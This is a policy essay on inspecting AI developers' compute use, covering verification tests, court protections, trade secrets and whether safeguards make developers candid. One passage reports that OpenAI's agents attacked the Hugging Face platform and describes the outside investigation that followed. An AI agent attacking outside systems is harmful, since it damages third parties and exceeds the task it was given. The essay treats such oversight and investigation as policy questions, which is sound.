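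False alarms could damage confidentiality as much as a spy could. When thousands of chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, a small change in the order of addition can slightly change the answer, so an honest developer's run may not repeat exactly. *SciCheck* allows for this by measuring the gap between the repeated and recorded results relative to how far the model moved during the segment. Allowing a larger gap reduces false alarms but makes cheating easier.

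Larger samples make false alarms more likely. If an honest record fails its test 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 45 percent in a sample of 60 honest records and about 95 percent in a sample of 300. But the inspector cannot ignore failures, because a cheat could then blame every false record on rounding.

Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to unclear results, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and finally temporary pauses and partial penalties. Each of the early steps lets the inspector see more. A hostile agency could therefore make the test too strict and use the failures to demand logs it already wanted.

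The rules should limit in advance what an inspector can examine after a failed test. The first response could be to repeat the test on different hardware. If it failed again, the inspector could examine that one record, with the developer present, and go further only if an independent expert agreed that rounding could not explain the difference. The agency should also have to publish how often honest test runs fail, since an unusually high rate would suggest a badly designed test.

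### When could officials use this?

Three studies of AI agreements between countries give different impressions of how close these methods are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could begin physical inspections immediately but that most of the technical methods need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues list the problems engineers must solve but set no date in their main findings.

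| Study | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Site visits, chip counts and cameras | One add-on device for existing chips in under two years; most other methods in years |
| Harack and colleagues | Not enough to verify rules on data-center computing | Special hardware and a data center that both sides have verified, within about five years |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programs, for some assurance | Methods that use chips, taps or sensors, which a developer could probably get around for now |

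The disagreement is partly about how much secrecy to preserve. Scher and Thiergart are relatively hopeful about early agreements because they think more access, such as letting inspectors into data centers, can often make up for missing technology. They call shared trusted computing "a tall order". Harack and colleagues want a system that could check even the computing of militaries and intelligence agencies without exposing it, and they assume that developers could spread a training run over many small sites. It makes sense that such a system would take longer. Together, the studies suggest that the first inspections would be the most intrusive and that developers would get better protection only later.

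The five-year timeline also depends on somebody doing the work. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-based methods more broadly. Those are small sums for equipment that might have to go on millions of chips. A first version of some parts could still be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration of their gateway in a few months.

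All three studies are mainly about governments trying to deceive each other. A company has fewer ways to cheat than a country, since it usually cannot tamper with chips at the factory or order an intelligence agency to help, so officials could probably use simpler equipment to check a domestic developer. The developer has less reason than officials to trust simpler equipment, because the government it fears may be able to pressure the chipmaker or the company that builds the taps.

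For now, officials could use a low-technology version of the same idea. The developer would file hashes of its job logs every week. At an inspection, inspectors would choose 300 entries at random from a log that might contain hundreds of thousands. They would read only those entries and the supporting records, on the developer's premises and under escort, and leave with only a yes-or-no answer. This would not catch a developer that had falsified its logs from the first day, but that would probably require help from several employees, whom inspectors could interview.

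## What can courts do, and do they act in time?

Courts can stop an inspection that has no legal basis and cancel a punishment that officials imposed for a bad reason. They are much worse at repairing a leak, because no order can make disclosed information secret again. Their speed varies widely. An American judge blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in under a month, while two European companies waited about four years for a ruling that the Commission's inspections of their offices had gone too far. A developer therefore benefits most from a judge who can act before its records leave the building, although a hearing at that stage may give a dishonest developer time to alter them.

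### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of commercial premises as well as homes. On 11 September 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) entered the customer area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and asked to search the working areas. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The US Supreme Court noted that the safety law did not expressly require one, but it sided with the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

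Officials can get this kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant, more easily than police can get theirs, because they don't need evidence that the company broke the law. They need only show that the visit meets reasonable standards, set by the legislature or the agency, for inspecting that particular site. For example, if an agency published a plan to visit every site with more than 10,000 chips once a year, a judge would probably approve a visit under that plan. The judge should more closely question a third visit in one year to a company that has just criticized a minister. But judges usually hear only from the agency at this stage, and the agency may not mention the criticism.

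Inspectors don't need a warrant if the owner lets them in. Developers that cooperate voluntarily, as in the American review of AI models, therefore give up the protection of a warrant.

Inspectors do not always need a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions for inspecting without one. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The statute must also serve as a rough substitute for a warrant, by making it clear to owners that they will be inspected and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

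The Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the ordinance down because it gave hoteliers no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. A demand for job logs resembles a demand for a guest register, so a developer should normally get the same chance to object before an agency fines it for refusing.

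### Is AI development a closely regulated industry?

AI development probably does not yet count as a "closely regulated" industry. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four industries it had ever put in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licenses and had to follow sanitary rules. American AI developers currently face less federal regulation than that, since no federal law appears to compel a compute inspection.

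The best counterargument comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of stone quarries. Quarries had no long tradition of government regulation, but the Court held that how pervasive and regular the regulation is matters more than how long it has existed. Otherwise, it reasoned, officials could never inspect a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. If Congress licensed large training runs and required regular visits, a government lawyer could plausibly argue that AI developers, like mines, can be inspected without a warrant.

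Even then, the government would have to show that it needed to enter without a warrant. The usual reason is that evidence may disappear, and a developer can edit a log faster than a quarry owner can repair a dangerous rock face. But good verification technology would weaken this argument. If the developer has already filed hash commitments, the inspector can detect later edits, so surprise matters less.

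A court would also have to analyze Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president inspect a company's premises, separately from other inspection laws. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a warrantless search is reasonable depends on the enforcement needs and privacy guarantees of each statute.

### Asking the cloud company instead

Instead of inspecting a developer, officials could seek information from the company that rents it chips. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines how the Constitution would limit this. Her main example is a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, including each customer's name, payment details and internet addresses.

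Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage figures. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs similarly. These records would cover most of what an inspector needs to estimate a FLOP total, so a developer that rents its chips has little constitutional protection against the simplest check.

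Encrypted training data and models are a harder case. Lu argues that customers who encrypt data can reasonably expect privacy because they have deliberately hidden it, like someone who locks a briefcase. Courts have not settled whether this applies to data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which had never earned Fourth Amendment protection. Lu replies, in effect, that later Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones give more weight to how much people store on their devices and how sensitive it is.

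The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it also matters whether a cloud company is acting on the government's behalf. Lu looks to cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires Google to report such images when it finds them but does not require it to search for them, so an appeals court held that Google's searches were private. For the same reason, a compute law that required a cloud company to report only what it already knew would probably not make the company a government agent. If the law ordered the company to look inside its customers' training jobs, a court might well treat it as one.

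Cloud companies could also object under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects judges to accept a requirement to report plain facts, such as how much compute a customer used, but to be more skeptical of a requirement to give an opinion on whether a model could help criminals. She also argues that forcing a company to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. This claim is more speculative, because it depends on seeing security software as an expression of the company's views on privacy, and some scholars think purely functional code expresses nothing. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the question.

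### How far inspectors may look

A warrant or an official decision does not let inspectors read everything in the building. EU courts have developed this limit mainly in competition cases, where the Commission can enter a company's offices under its own decision. That decision must state the inspection's subject and purpose.

In *Nexans* (2012), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, partly annulled a Commission inspection decision. The decision covered electric cables in general, but the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage underwater and underground cables. By the same logic, officials who suspected a developer of undercounting one training run could not automatically search all of its research. They could still look briefly at a document to see whether it was relevant.

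In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission was investigating the price the German railway company charged for electricity to run trains, but it had also told its inspectors about a separate complaint against a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The inspectors found documents on the second matter, and the Commission used them to order another inspection. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the later inspection decisions. Inspectors may follow up on something they find by chance, but the Commission may not brief them on an undeclared target and then treat what they find as a chance discovery. An AI inspectorate could break this rule by checking a FLOP figure while also looking, without declaring it, for evidence in a copyright dispute.

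Deutsche Bahn also argued that the Commission should have obtained a judge's permission before entering. The Court disagreed, because judges could review the inspection thoroughly afterwards. EU companies therefore have fairly good protection against overly broad inspections, but they may have to submit to them first.

Both cases concern competition law, but they rest on rights that are general principles of EU law, such as the right to a defense and protection from arbitrary interference. These rights would probably also apply when AI Office officials enter premises under Article 75a. They apply less clearly to Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission demand documents or access to a model without entering a building. A developer could still argue that a request for every job log went beyond the Commission's stated purpose. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model developers further rights,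 including to be told the exact grounds for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, to comment before the Commission takes it. A developer would find it harder to use *Deutsche Bahn* to stop officials from moving between AI Act questions, because Article 75a lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the whole Act.

### Proving retaliation

An agency that punishes a company usually has more than one possible reason. American courts handle mixed motives with a test from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). In that case, a school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court required the teacher to show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would probably have made the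 same decision without that speech.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used a version of this test in Anthropic's case. The company had to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The burden then shifted to the government, and Judge Rita Lin stressed that officials must show they *would* have acted the same way without the speech, not just that they *could* have.

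This distinction matters for compute inspections because an agency can nearly always find something to criticize. Suppose a developer misses a filing deadline and the agency fines it €10 million, a month after the developer opposed a bill. The fine may be lawful, but the agency should have to show that it would have fined a company that hadn't opposed the bill as much. Its case looks weak if it only sent reminders to the five other developers that filed late, but the developer will probably lose if the agency fined them too.

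Companies have trouble getting this far because the agency holds most of the evidence. Courts often decide ordinary challenges to agency decisions on the file the agency compiled. For constitutional claims such as retaliation, however, Lin accepted sworn statements from outside that file. In a 2026 case about federal employees' unions, an appeals court still upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points, because the government had a legitimate security reason and would have issued the order anyway.

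Officials may also pressure a company through its business partners. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of offering insurers lenient treatment if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official would risk the same violation by telling a cloud company that its inspection would go more smoothly if it stopped renting chips to a critic.

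A developer may have more trouble suing over a damaging inspection report. American due-process law does not usually protect a reputation by itself. A company has to show that the government also took away something the company had a legal right to, such as the chance to compete for public contracts. A report that a developer "concealed compute" might drive away many customers without meeting that test, unless another law attached a penalty to the finding.

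### Stopping a release, or getting paid for one

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the car company Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing employment records that the company had supplied as a federal contractor. The Supreme Court held that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Trade Secrets Act allowed Chrysler to sue directly. But it could ask a court to review the agency's decision, and the court could set that decision aside if the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The company must show that the decision was unlawful or unreasonable.

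A company can use this remedy only if it knows a release is coming. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company and consider its objections before releasing its confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act. The order does not require a warning when one agency gives a file to another, so unless another rule requires notice, a developer may learn of the transfer only after the second agency has read the file.

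If the secret is already out, the developer can try to recover its value from the government. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose its pesticide data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law had promised confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data contrary to the promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the law had made no such promise, or after 1978, because it knew how the agency could use the data and chose to submit them anyway to sell its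 pesticides.

The wording of a compute law could therefore determine whether developers have a claim. If the law promises secrecy and officials break that promise, a developer can argue that they took its property. If the law warns that the government may share findings, a developer that submits records anyway will find it harder to win compensation.

The developer would also have to prove how much the secret was worth and that the government caused the loss. If a hacker or corrupt official leaked it, the developer might have to claim negligence instead, because courts generally treat an act as a taking only if the government authorized it. The EU must compensate companies for damage its institutions cause, but the company has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, actual damage and a direct link between them.

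### Court time and model time

These cases show how long a company may wait for a useful ruling:

| Case | From official action to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California, temporary order | 27 days | Measures blocked |
| Anthropic, California, main ruling | 6 months | Most measures declared unlawful |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Nearly 7 months | Designation upheld |
| *Nexans* | About 3 years and 10 months | Inspection decision partly annulled |
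| *Deutsche Bahn* | About 4 years and 3 months | Later inspection decisions annulled |

If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, a 27-day suspension would take up about 15 percent of that model's time as the leader, which would be expensive but survivable. A six-month wait for a main ruling would take up all of it. By the time Lin gave her main ruling, officials were already discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company. Over the four years and three months of the *Deutsche Bahn* case, the developer would have released eight more models. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would be about 360 times larger by the end of the case, and few people would still care about the FLOP total that started the dispute.

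The D.C. Circuit's delay is especially discouraging because the court had agreed to expedite the case. According to the D.C. Circuit case history, it heard arguments on 19 May and took another four months to rule. Lin issued her temporary order only 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the government had announced its measures on social media, and a developer can hardly challenge a transfer that quickly if it doesn't know about it.

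Winning in court may also change little if the ruling comes late. The Commission still fined Nexans about €70 million in 2014 for its part in the high-voltage cable cartel, which the court had allowed it to investigate. In a trade secret case, a judge can order officials to return copies and stop using them, and can exclude improper evidence from a later proceeding. But an official who has learned a training method will still know it, as will any competitor he told.

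### National security and secret evidence

Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, which can make a weak government case much harder to challenge. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the April order that left Anthropic's designation in force came from Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao, who also decided the main question in September. Henderson's later dissent suggests that even a judge who doubts the government's legal argument may hesitate to overrule it during a war.

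Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She examined whether the officials' own conduct fit their claimed fear of sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's prediction that a system using Claude might fail to act when needed.

Compute inspections mostly involve facts that a judge can check, such as whether a training run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Answering that takes records and arithmetic, and an official's security experience doesn't make the calculation more reliable. Courts have more reason to defer to officials who are predicting what a hostile country could do with a stolen model. A court should separate these questions, because otherwise an agency could shield an ordinary accounting dispute from review by calling it a national security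 matter.

Secret evidence makes this harder because a company can't correct a mistake it isn't allowed to see. In cases about terrorist organizations, the D.C. Circuit has required the government to give notice before labeling a group, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless the government shows a particular need to act first. In August 2026 the court applied the same rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin followed these decisions. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only during the lawsuit, and she found that the company could readily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how its models work.

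A developer could often correct a compute finding even more easily. If inspectors had counted the same batch of synthetic data twice, an engineer might spot the error in the worksheet within minutes. There is usually little reason to hide this evidence from the developer, because most of it came from the developer. Disclosing an intelligence tip, however, could expose a source. In such cases British courts sometimes appoint a "special advocate", a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with that party, so he may not learn of an innocent explanation. This would be a serious handicap in a technical case, and the advocate would need help from an independent engineer with clearance.

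### What a hearing before inspection costs

In *Barlow's*, the government argued that requiring a warrant would remove the advantage of surprise while giving owners only slightly more privacy, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011). The Supreme Court answered that officials could obtain a warrant without telling the owner. The judge then hears no objection from the company, but a full hearing where the company could object would also warn it of the inspection.

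The danger of that warning depends on what inspectors already hold. Suppose a developer files a hash of its job logs every week during a 90-day training run. If it learns of an inspection just before the next filing, it can alter about seven days of logs, or 8 percent of the run, without contradicting an earlier hash. With daily filings, it could alter only about 1 percent.

*Patel* suggests a way to surprise a developer and still give it a hearing. The Court said that an officer who reasonably suspected a hotelier of tampering could guard the register until the hearing. Inspectors could similarly arrive unannounced with a warrant, copy the disputed records onto an encrypted drive and leave it with a neutral custodian. They would not read the records until a judge had heard both sides. The developer could keep working from its own copy, so the wait need not delay a model release.

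The law could give the judge 14 days to rule on access, slightly less time than Lin took to issue her temporary order. That is a tight deadline for a technical dispute, so the government would need a small group of judges who have security clearances and can call on independent experts immediately. The developer would also need to file evidence under seal, because a public filing would reveal the trade secrets it wants to protect. If officials had credible evidence of immediate danger, they could read the records at once but would have to justify this to the judge within three days. The danger would have to be specific, because otherwise officials would soon treat every inspection as an emergency.

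The judge should order both sides to preserve their records. A developer that destroys evidence to obstruct a federal investigation already risks up to 20 years in prison, but inspectors can also delete records, so the agency should have to keep its access logs, drafts of its findings and the messages in which officials discussed whom to inspect. If the developer later claims retaliation, those messages will probably be the best evidence of why the agency inspected it.

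## Do safeguards make developers more candid?

Safeguards probably make developers more candid, but only about some facts. Candor here means telling inspectors more relevant facts than the law requires, such as the reason for a gap in a job log. A developer that keeps quiet because it fears a leak may speak up once leaks become less likely, but one that is hiding a violation has less reason to, because honest enforcement would hurt it too. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in compute inspections, so the evidence comes from developers' statements and from older reporting programs in aviation and cybersecurity.

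### What the industry asked for in 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers report large training runs every quarter. According to the Federal Register (2024), the rule would have covered training runs above 10^26 operations and acquisitions of very large clusters of fast-linked chips. Companies would have notified BIS of their plans by email. BIS would then have sent them questions about their training, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests, and it could have added other topics. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

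The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information it proposed to collect from developers "extremely sensitive" and promised to protect it under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, but that section may not stop other agencies from seeing it. BIS also wanted to find out whether the government needed to stimulate the development of advanced models or support particular types. A developer could reasonably have wondered whether its answers would help officials decide which companies to support.

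The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, supported the rule's aims but asked BIS to collect only essential data, explain how it would secure them, and offer a safer way to file than email. It also wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests. It argued that such measures would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) also asked for confidentiality, secure storage and an exemption. Neither group asked BIS to keep the reports from other agencies. They may have thought section 705(d) already did so, or worried more about hackers and competitors.

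Both groups also wanted companies to report less often, and both thought BIS's estimate of the work, 5,000 hours a year or about 333 for each of 15 companies, was too low. Their comments therefore reflect a dislike of paperwork as well as a fear of leaks. Because the comments are about compulsory answers, we can learn little from them about what developers would volunteer.

The proposal relied on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. BIS sent developers one compulsory survey in January 2024, but without the quarterly reports, researchers can't compare developers' answers before and after BIS improved its safeguards.

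### Joining a review with secret terms

The American review of AI models under Executive Order 14409 should be a better test of willingness because it is voluntary. In August 2026 Semafor reported industry concerns that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about its unpublished framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organizations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. The organizations argued that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

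These reports describe what companies might do but don't count how many refused. The worry still makes sense, because a confidentiality promise can't reassure a company that hasn't read it. Even a count of who joined would be hard to interpret, because the companies that saw the framework were mostly large, and large developers have other reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts.

### The dispute over private evaluators

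Developers have similar fears about private evaluators they choose themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its anonymous sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

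Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. According to Reuters, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October.

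The dispute suggests that a firewall around a government inspectorate would not remove all of developers' reluctance to be candid, because they worry about what evaluators will remember even when no government is involved.

An earlier investigation shows how an evaluator's dependence on access can affect its report. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The researchers said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators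 had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact.

A voluntary government review has the same weakness as a private one. If officials publish an embarrassing report, the next developer may be less willing to let them in. An inspectorate with a legal right to return would depend less on a developer's goodwill.

### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to tell an inspector about a failed training run that explains a gap in its logs. Telling him would end the inspection sooner, but someone might later misuse the information. The developer should volunteer it if:

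benefit > chance of misuse × loss from misuse

Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit of speaking is $2 million and the loss from misuse would be $500 million. The developer breaks even when the chance of misuse is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 percent. It should speak if the chance is 0.3 percent, where the expected loss is $1.5 million, but stay silent if the chance is 0.5 percent, where the expected loss is $2.5 million.

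A small chance of misuse can therefore be enough to make a company withhold information. If an office has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, as in the earlier example of extra copies, the cumulative chance reaches 0.4 percent after about 73 days. A developer that treated any breach as a full loss might hand over the file if the agency would delete it within ten weeks, but not if the agency would keep it for a year.

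An agency can also change the other two numbers:

| Change | Benefit | Loss | Developer stays silent above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4% |
| The agency decides faster | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| The developer leaves out technical details | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Both | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |

In this example, asking for less detail helps more than deciding faster or halving the chance of misuse, though halving it would be a considerable achievement for most security teams.

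A developer acts on its own estimate of the chance of misuse, which may be far off. Leaks of research secrets are hard to detect, so the developer has little data to tell a 0.2 percent chance from a 2 percent chance. A safeguard that nobody outside the agency knows about could reduce leaks without making any developer more candid. The people who decide may also be more cautious than the formula implies. A company lawyer who approves a disclosure can expect blame if the information leaks, but probably little credit if the inspection ends a month early.

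The model also predicts that developers will mostly volunteer harmless facts. If misuse would cost only $4 million, the same $2 million benefit makes disclosure worthwhile unless the chance of misuse exceeds 50%. An inspectorate could therefore receive a lot of voluntary information and still miss the most valuable part.

Confidentiality does much less to make a developer admit a violation. Suppose a developer discovers that a model crossed the compute threshold, which would bring new duties costing $10 million. The law requires it to report this, so reporting would be compliance rather than candor, but the incentives are similar. Even if officials could never misuse the information, the developer would give up $10 million to gain $2 million. Now suppose that hiding the violation carries a 20 percent chance of discovery and a $60 million fine, for an expected cost of $12 million. With no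 risk of misuse, reporting would then leave the developer $4 million better off than hiding. If misuse would cost the developer $500 million, that advantage disappears once the chance of misuse reaches 0.8 percent. Inspectors therefore need both good safeguards and a credible chance of catching violations.

### Confidential reports about aviation safety

Aviation has the most encouraging record of voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The pilots' association AOPA describes this separation as a buffer between the people who report problems and those who police aviation.

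The reporter writes his name and contact details on a strip attached to the form. NASA returns the strip and keeps no record of who he is, according to a copy of the form published by NASA (2021). NASA also removes the names of people and companies from the report. The FAA promises not to use these reports for discipline, and NASA promises not to provide them for that use. These promises don't cover accidents or crimes. The FAA also offers limited immunity from its penalties as an incentive if the reporter files within ten days of the incident.

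According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, annual reports rose about 18 percent, from 90,100 in 2014 to 106,087 in 2023. They fell to 65,656 in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The system has received more than two million reports in 48 years, and NASA says it has never breached a reporter's identity. This is NASA's own assessment, but repeated breaches would have been hard to hide from the pilots who keep using the system.

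People clearly do report their mistakes voluntarily when they have good protection. The numbers can't isolate the effect of confidentiality, because reporters also get limited immunity and many want safer flights. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare similar groups of pilots with and without each protection. In the model's terms, the reporting system offers a real benefit and makes misuse less likely and less harmful.

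Anonymity, the most important safeguard, would also work poorly for compute. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report about a cluster of 50,000 chips could probably come from only a few companies, even with the name removed. A developer's report might also contain a secret worth $500 million, which a pilot's report rarely does. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, an October 2026 report by Ryan, describes a new FAA order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups. The order may become a closer parallel, but it is too recent to know whether it encourages the groups to share more.

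Candor doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. In March 2026 an airliner struck a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross a runway at LaGuardia Airport, killing two pilots. Ellis and Hicken (2026), in *‘Please do something’*, found at least a dozen reports about the airport in NASA's database from the previous two years, including several of near collisions. The reports described confusing instructions from controllers, and the pilot whose plea gave the article its title had written to NASA the summer before. They did not predict this particular accident, though, and regulators had not necessarily verified them. An inspectorate should tell developers what it did with the facts they volunteered. Otherwise, developers may reasonably conclude that there was no point in taking the risk.

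### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is closer to compute inspections because companies, rather than individuals, decide what to share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages them to give the government and each other "indicators" of attacks, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. The act protects companies from liability if they follow its procedures. In 2016 the government opened a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that distributes indicators to all participants in real time. The system hides the source of each indicator, and officials need a company's consent to reveal its identity to other agencies.

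Participation rose at first and then fell sharply, even though the legal protection remained in force. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published the figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | Not given |
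| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The rebound in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the system's public collection and 83 percent in its federal collection. Without it, the total would have been only about 1.5 million. A system can therefore look active even when most of its members share very little.

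The earlier collapse, a 93 percent fall between 2020 and 2022, also came largely from a single participant. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes it mainly to a federal agency that stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring data from its own system. So even a government agency, which needed no protection from lawsuits, withheld information when it doubted the technical arrangements.

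Participants left the system despite its legal protection, but not necessarily because they feared misuse. The inspector general blamed weak recruitment. CISA, which runs the system, had stopped promoting it in May 2022, and at least one major organization did not know it existed. In the latest review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organizations. Those it interviewed found the system useful, but companies that had already left might have answered differently.

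Companies may also have moved to other channels. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, found that sharing improved overall in 2023 and 2024. It lists alternatives such as FBI briefings, a portal for defense contractors and devices that collect threat data from energy networks. A drop in participation in one system therefore does not necessarily mean that companies have become less candid. Similarly, a compute inspectorate that counted only the forms it received could miss what developers told inspectors in person.

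The act's recent lapses could provide a better test. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. If companies shared much less during the lapses and resumed afterwards, the legal protection probably mattered, though a researcher would have to separate out the effects of the government shutdown that accompanied the first lapse. In a November 2026 letter, 35 business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the act's "legal certainty", according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. They were lobbying to extend the act to 2035, so their letter is weaker evidence than a measured drop in sharing would be.

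Congress wrote the cyber act so that information the government received before the act expired would stay protected afterwards. A compute law needs the same provision. Without it, a developer deciding what to reveal today would have to guess whether a future Congress will renew the protection, and the cyber act's current extension runs only to 11 December 2026.

### When secrecy shields a company

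Stronger confidentiality can also protect a company from deserved criticism. Reuters notes that the information developers value most can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method might be both a trade secret and the reason a model behaves dangerously. If the developer alone decides what to redact, it can remove embarrassing information along with valuable information.

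Secrecy claims can become routine, as they did in American chemical regulation. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets companies mark information they give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. The EPA said it lacked the resources to challenge many of these claims. It challenged about 14 a year, mostly involving health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims.

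The 95 percent figure does not prove abuse, since a notice counts even if the company marked only one genuine secret. The withdrawals are stronger evidence, because companies gave up claims as soon as they were asked to defend them. But the EPA chose claims it already doubted, so we can't infer that nearly all the others were excessive. In 2016 Congress changed the law to make companies justify most claims when they file them. The EPA must review a share of claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

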